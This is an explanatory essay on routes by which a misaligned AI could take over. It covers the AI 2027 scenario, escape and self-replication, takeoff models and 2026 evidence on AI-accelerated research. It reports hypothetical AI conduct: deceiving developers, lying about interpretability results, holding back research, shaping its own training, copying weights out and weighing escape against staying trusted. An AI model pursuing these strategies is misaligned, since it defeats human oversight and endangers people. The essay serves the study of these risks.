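# How a misaligned AI could take over from humans, and why the most likely route is hard to identify

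## What a takeover is and what every route must achieve

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals humans would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) used nearly this definition to compare seven scenarios that other researchers had described. A takeover requires no robots and no violence. It could be an attack that lasts hours, or it could happen gradually, as people hand decisions to machines over a long period and then find that they cannot take them back.

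In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, and that the cycle would leave humans far behind. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale traces this idea from Good through the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing it. Some of the best-known AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have since voiced serious concern about a takeover. Other people think the concern rests on premises that nobody has established.

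A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that some philosophers apply the word "misaligned" to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. In both senses, misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Takeover scenarios require a much more misaligned system, such as one that gives far too little weight to humans keeping their power, or one that values something else enough to outweigh it.

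Even a badly misaligned AI may fail to take over. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good enough safeguards might keep an unaligned system under control. A takeover requires a route, which is a causal sequence leading from the misaligned AI to the takeover, and each route can fail.

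### Extinction, misuse and loss of control

Takeover and human extinction can happen together or separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three endpoints (biological extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human agency) and treats any one of them as an existential catastrophe. A takeover falls under the loss of agency, and may or may not lead to extinction. For one of the slower scenarios they review, Clarke and Martin guess that there is about an even chance of the AI systems leaving some humans alone. Extinction could also happen without a takeover if an AI launched an attack that killed everyone and wrecked the machines it ran on, since nothing would then be left in control.

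Misuse differs from an AI takeover in whose goals prevail. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two dangers as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Such a system may disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people who control it have unparalleled power. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would be a disaster but not an AI takeover, because the AI would be serving human goals. The distinction is less clear when a misaligned AI works through human allies who believe they are giving the orders.

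Lawmakers and AI companies more often speak of "loss of control", a much broader term than "takeover". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo the results. A US Senate bill of September 2025, described in the same paper, is broader than this single-operator definition and includes systems that act contrary to instructions, depart from established rules or operate outside their intended scope. Read literally, it might cover a customer-service chatbot that grants discounts against company policy. Uuk and colleagues cite a more useful scale, which separates mere deviation from "bounded" loss of control (severe but possible to interrupt) and "strict" loss of control (severe and lasting), the category that includes takeover.

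*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the literature seldom says exactly what people lose when they lose control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion, as the sunrise is. Whoever is in control must be able to choose and revise goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

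Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that they stop doing what people set them up to do, though no AI is running them. Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems gain the control that humans lose.

### Why an AI might seek power

For almost any goal, a system that plans competently towards it will do better with more money, computing power and information, and with less interference. It will also do better if nobody switches it off, since a machine that is off can't fetch the coffee, to use the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example. Humans who might shut the system down or retrain it are therefore an obstacle, and power over them is useful whether the final goal is curing a disease or making paperclips. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very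 different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The argument, which goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, doesn't assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise this idea mathematically in 2021. They measure the power of a position by how well an agent starting there could do with its best plan, averaged over the goals it might have. Then they reshuffle the rewards among the possible states of the world and count how often each choice is best. In a simple example, one choice leads to shutdown, which is a single permanent state, and the other leads to a room with two states, in either of which the agent can remain. If each of the three states is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, entering the room is the better choice two times out of three. The proportion rises if the room contains more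 states. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes what people infer from them. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent may not pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money helps with nearly every goal, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad also argues that counting states can support the opposite conclusion. If we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states with no exit, the same theorem implies that most agents will enter it and stay there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

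Another objection is that modern language models understand moral instructions quite well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, whether it would give every human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused with sensible reasons. This is the weakest part of the case, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it does on a long task with real tools.

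Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, ends up between the two camps. Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose preferences over outcomes an observer knows nothing about, and finds that power is indeed a convergent goal. But in many situations the available options have no ranking by power until one knows what the agent is after, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That exception matters a great deal here, because it makes the motive depend partly on the means: the better the routes to takeover work, the stronger the reason to expect a misaligned AI to try one. (Real systems may not maximise expected utility at all, which Tarsney concedes is a substantive assumption.)

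Experiments have not settled the question. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make power-seeking dangerous, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the test environment. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review provides little evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

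### The four tasks

An AI that sought lasting power over humans would have to gain resources or a position of influence, avoid being stopped early, remove humans' ability to take back control, and keep itself supplied with electricity, chips and maintenance afterwards. Routes differ mainly in how the AI would accomplish these four tasks and which one is hardest.

A model begins as a set of weights, the numbers learned in training, on computers that belong to someone else. To affect the world, it needs computing power, money or machinery, or a position in which its output already determines what happens. For example, a system that directs a company's research influences the results without owning any servers. A takeover may not require superhuman intelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and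 command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

Until a takeover is well advanced, people can shut the system down, retrain it or cut off its access. The system must therefore stay hidden, appear harmless, move faster than people can respond, or become so useful that nobody with the authority to stop it wants to. This requirement is the strongest reason for scepticism about sudden takeovers. A reader commenting on an article about takeover from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours objected that there is no test data for subjugating all of humanity. The reader argued that knowledge comes from trial and error, so a first attempt would contain mistakes that defenders could exploit. If the system accumulated power slowly instead, rival AIs with other goals would have time to appear.

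Great damage alone does not accomplish the third task, because societies have recovered from wars, plagues and coups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that anyone claiming an outcome would be existential must explain how people would permanently lose their options for recovery. Killing or disarming people would prevent recovery. People might also become so dependent on the AI systems that switching them off would cause famine, in which case they would still be physically able to reverse course but would never do so.

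The last task gets the least attention in fiction, but chips wear out, and power stations need fuel and repairs. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who disagreed about the timing, Cotra said that AIs would seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity fully extinct. But Cotra also thinks this milestone would come late and that weaker ones may matter more, such as how many people it takes to sustain a given number of AIs and whether those people need expertise or can simply follow directions. A takeover that leaves humans alive could rely on human workers for a long time, and the AI would then need those workers' cooperation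 more than it would need robots.

Under this scheme, a takeover doesn't require a single plan, or even an intention to take over. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people, and humans carry out most of the four tasks themselves.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return

The most direct solution to the third task is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition combined. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with rivalry between states, adds that the holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world can also be harder than destroying it, which takes only one success,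 because a ruler has to withstand every later attack.

The nearest historical case is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers favoured a preventive strike. As pimpale recounts, President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths, and Soviet bombers and missiles later ended the opportunity. Since then, anyone seeking domination has had to defeat nuclear deterrence, either by removing the victim's ability or will to retaliate or by making retaliation not matter. The last of these might be easier for a misaligned AI than for a government, because threats to cities would not deter a system indifferent to the people in them, although threats to its data centres and power supply might.

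*Demonstrating Restraint* considers it far from clear that such a lead is attainable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's systems but still fail against one a small step behind, so that no single advance is ever decisive. Frightened governments might also sabotage or bomb the leading project before it got that far. However, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could turn a small lead into a large one if each generation speeds up the next by enough. Much therefore depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts years, several projects may advance together and hold each other back.

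These doubts apply most to takeover by a lone AI system. Many AIs acting together might have such an advantage even if no single one does, and a society that cannot function without its AI systems may never put up the resistance that a lone system would have to overcome.

The point of no return, the moment after which humans can no longer regain control, may come well before any of this is visible. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that people planning against the danger should focus on this date rather than the day AI systems openly hold political power. In one example, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, other groups are about to build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the risk. Humans are still formally in charge, but the outcome may already be settled. In another, AI-driven persuasion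 has made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the problem seriously, even though the AI involved is not capable of much else. Kokotajlo allows that humans might lose influence gradually over years, in which case there would be no single date of no return.

### Telling the scenarios apart

Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to distinguish the stories they examined: how fast AI capabilities grow, whether one system takes over or many, and how the systems' goals go wrong. Developers train a system towards a target, such as a score. In an outer alignment failure, the system learns the target faithfully, but the target is a poor stand-in for what people want. In an inner alignment failure, the system learns some other goal, perhaps because seeking influence happened to help it score well.

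Two scenarios show how widely the variables can range. In the inner-misaligned version of the "brain in a box", a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like the present one, with a goal that arose more or less by accident in training. Once its intelligence explosion is over, nobody can stop it. In the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, many AI systems spread through policing, business and manufacturing without any sudden jump. They pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported life satisfaction. They hit those targets, but the targets drift further from actual safety and wellbeing, and human influence shrinks with no single moment at which it is lost.

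Clarke and Martin doubt that the kind of alignment failure makes much practical difference in the fast scenario, since either kind of system could overpower everyone. In the slow scenarios, it affects the timing. When the training target is closer to what people want, the point of no return tends to come later, which gives people more time to act. But accidents along the way also tend to be fewer and milder, which removes some of the warnings that might have led people to use that time.

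A different way to divide the subject is by method. Benjamin Hilton's catalogue for 80,000 Hours lists seven techniques that a power-seeking AI, or several working together, might use:

1. hacking computer systems
2. gaining financial resources
3. persuading or coercing particular people
4. gaining broader social influence, for instance over politics or public debate
5. developing new technology
6. scaling up its own capabilities, through better algorithms, more computing power or more data
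7. developing destructive capacity, which includes control of weapons and threats to things people need to survive

Hilton adds that the techniques could feed into one another and that it is difficult to say which are most likely. He also notes that systems more intelligent than humans could devise plans nobody has thought of. Most of the list concerns gaining resources and position. Destructive capacity is the item most directly related to removing humans' ability to fight back. No item deals specifically with keeping the power stations and chip factories running afterwards, which is the task that Cotra's milestone concerns.

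## Taking control from inside an AI company

An AI company owns the computers a misaligned AI would need, and it uses its best models to build better ones. A model that could steer this work might gain lasting control without leaving the company's computers, if the company and then the government came to depend on what the model produced. The best-known account of this route is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025.

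*AI 2027* starts from the present and works forward, with its authors repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. The title refers to the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland explained many of their choices to Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview released in August 2026 and recorded earlier that year. They wanted to include as much detail as they could while keeping the story plausible, so most of the details are probably wrong, and they stand by the general shape more than by any single event.

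### The plot of AI 2027

OpenBrain, an invented American company, leads the field. In early 2026, AI software progress is about 1.5 times as fast with the help of its models as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027, the models start doing nearly all of OpenBrain's coding. China, which has much less computing power, steals the weights of OpenBrain's model and ends up only a few months behind. OpenBrain's models then do more and more of the research, and progress from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, takes about a year.

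The models' goals go wrong in stages. Training rewards answers that sound good over answers that are right, so the early models flatter people without having any plan. Later models develop drives towards outcomes their developers don't want, which the developers try to train out but don't quite succeed. By late 2027 a model called Agent-4 has long-term goals of its own and deliberately deceives people. In the scenario, the AI starts with a jumble of competing drives, reflects on how to reconcile them, and ends up wanting things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but the scenario needed a specific goal and no other seemed much more likely.

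OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to build a successor, Agent-5, that serves the company. Agent-4 plans instead to give Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Before it can do so, researchers catch it lying about the results of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. That research might have exposed Agent-4. An employee resigns, and the warning signs reach the New York Times. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to slow down. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is close behind, and the people voting would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. They carry on, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as planned.

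From here the AI mostly needs people to do what they already want to do. OpenBrain's staff ask for its strategic advice because it is better than their own, and within months the AI is making nearly all the strategic decisions. Officials adopt it a little later, when they see how much more their colleagues get done with it. The AI uses the race with China as an argument for wider deployment, and its remaining opponents lose credibility. Eventually the government depends on it so heavily that a shutdown is very unlikely.

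Lifland places the point of no return around the end of 2027. Nothing visible marks it. Life goes on much as before for two more years while robots build more robots, and humans still formally approve decisions. Only in 2030, once it can survive without people, does the AI kill nearly everyone. (Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would really do this below 50%, because keeping humans alive would cost it so little.)

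In this scenario, the AI gets its resources and influence from the company, which keeps it running because it is useful. The hard part for the AI is staying trusted until nobody can take them away.

### Why staying might beat escaping

Lifland credits Kokotajlo with arguing that a misaligned AI would do better to stay inside its company than to copy itself to outside computers and work from there, as it often does in stories. This is mainly because of computing power. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, and a runaway model couldn't take over many of the others before somebody noticed. The models still inside the companies would have far more hardware with which to improve, so they would probably reach superintelligence first.

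Escape also increases the risk of detection, and that risk grows as the model spreads. People who find it will have a clear reason to unite against it. A model that stays inside the company has to hide its goals from staff and monitoring systems for as long as they could still stop it, but its presence is not suspicious because its developers put it there.

Filan summed up the choice as one between more freedom outside the company and more resources inside it. Lifland thought this left out access to decision-makers, which may matter even more than access to chips. A model that stays can come to direct the company and then the government, whereas one that leaves has to make deals from a weak position. An escaped model might find a country willing to host it, but few countries have enough chips. A middle course is for the model to let a rival government steal it while making the theft look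 like the government's own idea.

This comparison depends on the company continuing to trust the model. If developers are about to discover the model's goals, it has much less to lose by leaving.

### If several companies are level

OpenBrain has no close American rival because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors began writing in early 2024, and changing this later would have affected the whole story. Lifland now expects a closer race. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Steven Veld's variant for the AI Futures Project, puts two competitors only one month behind OpenBrain.

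A close race between AI companies would probably narrow the gap between the models they use internally and those the public can see. It would also leave different people in charge of different models, so they could check one another, and some of those models could help watch for rogue AI. But companies that don't trust each other might race harder and take less care.

Filan reckoned that if three AI companies were equally advanced, a third of the government might listen to a misaligned AI inside one of them, or that AI would have a one-in-three chance of becoming the government's favourite. Lifland suspected that the favourite would win most of the influence, since officials who rely on one company's models could easily crush its competitors. A small lead might also grow, because two months is a long time in a fast takeoff, and the leader could buy chips from companies with worse models,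 since the chips would be worth more to it. Lifland was not confident about any of this, and the outcome depends partly on whether misaligned AIs in different companies would cooperate.

Escape is also less attractive to a misaligned model when AI companies are closely matched, because more AI systems outside its company would be able to compete with it or search for it. But the model may have to escape if other companies have aligned models that can prove it is misaligned. If they can't prove it, the model is probably still better off gaining influence inside its company and bargaining later.

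### How AI research could speed itself up

This route doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because people could hand their decisions to AI at any pace. But faster AI progress would help the AI a great deal, because researchers would have less time to notice a problem and outsiders would know less about what the company had built.

The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each stage of progress to the next without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide. In Lifland's illustration, three years of human work at five times the normal speed takes three fifths of a year. The summary chart in *AI 2027* assumes a speed-up of 4 from an AI that can do all the coding, 25 from one that is superhuman at AI research as a whole, and 2,000 from a superintelligence.

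Lifland has since identified a mistake in the accompanying forecast of when coding would become automatic. It treated research that runs twice as fast as if it produced progress twice as fast, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further gain takes more work. The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, released an improved model in December 2025 that allows for this. In its simplest form, the model has three quantities:

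- **Software efficiency (S)** is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power.
- **Research effort (E)** is how much useful research they do per month. It depends on how many experiments they can run and on "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
- **Research stock (R)** is all the effort accumulated so far.

Each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by M orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and requires β (beta) orders of magnitude more research stock. So M measures how much improvements in AI help research, and β measures how quickly research gets harder.

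If we choose units in which all three quantities start at 1, the rules become E = S^M and R = S^β. Solving the second for S gives S = R^(1/β). Effort is the rate at which the stock grows, so:

dR/dt = E = S^M = R^(M/β)

When M equals β, the exponent is 1 and the stock grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When M is greater than β, the growth rate keeps rising. When M is less than β, the growth rate keeps falling, but progress never stops.

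If M = 3 and β = 2, then dR/dt = R^1.5. The solution is R = 1/(1 − t/2)², so software efficiency is S = 1/(1 − t/2). One unit of time is how long the research stock would take to double at the starting pace. Software efficiency reaches 10 at t = 1.8, 100 at t = 1.98 and 1,000 at t = 1.998, so each tenfold gain takes a tenth as long as the last.

If M is lowered to 1 and β stays at 2, the equation becomes dR/dt = R^0.5, whose solution is R = (1 + t/2)², and S is 1 + t/2. The first tenfold gain in S takes 18 units of time and the second takes another 180. These values of M and β make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real ones.

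| Values | Time for the first tenfold gain in S | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 3, β = 2 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| M = 2, β = 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| M = 1, β = 2 | 18 | 180 | 1,800 |

In the top row, software efficiency becomes infinite at t = 2. That can't happen, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then. The simplified model treats M and β as constants and leaves out several limits. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips. Lifland recalled that in the full model even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only about 15 times, because progress would still be limited by the number of experiments and the skill in choosing them. Better research taste gets more from each experiment, so Lifland expects any very fast explosion to come mainly from taste. But taste and software efficiency must also have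 limits. As research approaches them, M falls or β rises, and an explosion that began above the threshold can drop below it. The full model also lets the supply of chips grow, which counteracts this slowdown.

Nobody knows M or β precisely. To estimate M, the modellers asked people how much research taste varies between the median and the best researcher at an AI company, and looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other fields. They estimated β by fitting the model to progress since about 2012. According to Lifland, there was essentially no public research on how fast AI improves at research taste, the quantity that matters most for M. Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten.

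### Measurements from 2026

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. Staff of METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

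METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

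METR's team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up and the analysis of bottlenecks, the parts most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

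The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the pace is now several months ahead of that in *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he concedes that the evidence from public models alone is weaker, since someone looking only at those could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise steady pace. Public tests may not resolve the question soon either, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

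A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' work, which Cotra (2026) roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities come from better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, discoveries increase with the square root of labour, so making them two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Discoveries have also become harder during the months of faster progress, which might raise the figure to about ten. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, and regards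 the estimate as very uncertain.

If this acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the AI Futures model, the rate could double on either side of the threshold. Even if M were below β, a burst of new AI labour would raise the growth rate, which would then fall as discoveries became harder. An explosion would require the rate to keep rising without extra chips.

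Tom Davidson, who has built takeoff models of his own, makes a similar distinction. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the assessment counts as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labour. The evidence for this stage is now much stronger than Davidson had expected.
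2. More labour produces more total research effort, even if the supply of computing power is fixed. Doubled progress rules out the most extreme claims about bottlenecks, but computing power could still become the limit a little later.
3. More effort produces better AI. Davidson became slightly more optimistic about this stage, because some of the recent progress came from research being easier than expected.

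The first two stages correspond roughly to M, and the last to β. So Davidson's main remaining doubt is whether M will stay high once experiments become scarce.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor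 in recent gains.

These two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. AI might contribute a lot to research but only offset its growing difficulty, which would keep progress on its old trend. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the interview. Anthropic's figures can't represent the whole industry.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with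 their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Most of those weaknesses are in research taste, the ability Lifland considers most important for a fast explosion. They suggest that this ability is lagging behind, which is consistent with METR's finding, since that concerned well-specified tasks. But Epoch's work differs from designing AI models, and Epoch didn't test the companies' strongest internal systems.

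Those systems may be very different. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is clearly right on the route in *AI 2027*, because internal use gives a model access to the research and hides its abilities from people outside the company. But a model that is hard to control in a test doesn't necessarily have a long-term plan to shape its successors.

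In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which concerns AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

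### Where the route could break

*AI 2027* has more modelling behind its forecast of research speed than behind any other part, and much less behind the AI's misalignment. The team worked out the AI's goals in whiteboard discussions, and Lifland said they probably wrote the AI as misaligned because that was the team's median view at the start. He also said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to succeed. Someone could therefore accept the whole account of faster research and still doubt that a model like Agent-4 would have stable long-term goals that conflict with ours.

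If M is less than β, or if experiments soon limit progress, the AI would have to hide its goals for years instead of months. It would go through more rounds of testing, and its human colleagues would have more time to understand it. It could still take control this way, but it would need a degree of patience and consistency that nobody has shown a model to have.

People could also stop the takeover. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers catch the AI lying, and the takeover continues only because a committee votes to race. In the scenario's other ending, the company responds to the same warning by slowing down, bringing in outside researchers and switching to models whose written reasoning staff can monitor. It eventually builds a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and officials, which avoids an AI takeover but gives a handful of people power over everyone else.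 Lifland said he and his co-authors had trouble writing a realistic good ending in which alignment takes more than two or three extra months, because it required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe.

Company leaders won't necessarily defer to the AI either. A company can see whether code runs, but it often can't tell for years whether strategic advice was good, so it may be much less obvious than the scenario implies that the AI advises better than people do. Leaders could also take a model's advice while keeping the ability to shut it down. The main reason to expect them to give up that ability is competition, since a company that waits for human approval may fall behind one that doesn't.

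Finally, Agent-4 has to give Agent-5 the intended goals. Filan objected that if alignment is very hard for humans, it will probably be very hard for AIs too, yet Agent-4 succeeds more or less on its first attempt. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are related, and pointed out that in the story Agent-4 holds back some of its capability research to gain time. His most confident reply was that Agent-4 would put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could, after adjusting for quality.

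Passing on an existing goal might also be easier than instilling a new one. Humans have to steer training away from the goals it tends to produce, while Agent-4 got its goals from that training and might only need to let it happen again. Lifland considered a version in which any sufficiently capable AI comes to value power for its own sake, so Agent-4 would not have to do anything. Filan pointed out that an Agent-5 that valued power would want it for itself, possibly at Agent-4's expense. An AI might instead change itself gradually, checking at each step that its goals had survived. This would depend on how companies train their models, and Filan assumed that they train each large new network from scratch.

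Like its developers, a misaligned model may therefore be unsure what the next model will want. That would give it a reason to slow down the research that would soon produce its replacement, and also a reason to escape. Lifland thought this might be the strongest case for escaping, because a model that can't pass on its goals will lose if it stays, but would have at least a small chance of succeeding outside.

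## Escaping to outside computers and attacking networks

A model's weights are files, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. If a misaligned model copied its weights onto machines outside its developer's control, the developer could no longer retrain those copies or switch them off. The copies would have to earn or steal money to pay for computing, spread to more machines, and use network access to gain leverage over services people depend on, such as payments, hospitals and electricity. A model that its developer trusts probably has better prospects inside the company, so escaping mainly suits a model that expects its developer to expose or replace it.

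### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a detailed version of this story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all. According to SuperSummary's summary of the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Sable has goals Galvanic didn't intend, and it subtly influences its own later training so that those goals survive. It copies itself onto outside computers, pays for more computing with money it steals and earns, and finds people to work for it. Later it releases an engineered disease. The survivors hand more and more work and computing power to AI, and Sable eventually becomes superintelligent.

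In *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction". Each of their choices may seem plausible, but a story that depends on many such choices is unlikely to come true as a whole. They are more confident of the ending because they think many paths lead to it. They also explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. If Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence, so even in their view the AI may not need to escape.

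Sable's design also affects how well it could hide. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling, the book's Sable has a human-like long-term memory and runs as a single mind. The video replaces this with many separate copies that reason in text, as today's models do, to show that the danger may not require a major breakthrough in design. Separate copies could hide more easily, because a single mind spread over many machines would need fast connections between them. But the copies would have to message each other to coordinate, and defenders might intercept those messages.

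### Tests of self-replication

*RepliBench* (2025) divides the first part of this route into four stages: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copies running for a long time. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five models. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of simple security setups, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication yet.

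Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reached a more alarming conclusion the same year, reporting that 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate themselves. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale, because the two studies available to them conflicted. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. Pan's systems had to start a second working copy on a machine they could already use, which is much easier than getting past a company's security, finding a way to pay and staying hidden.

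AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. However, AISI judged that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

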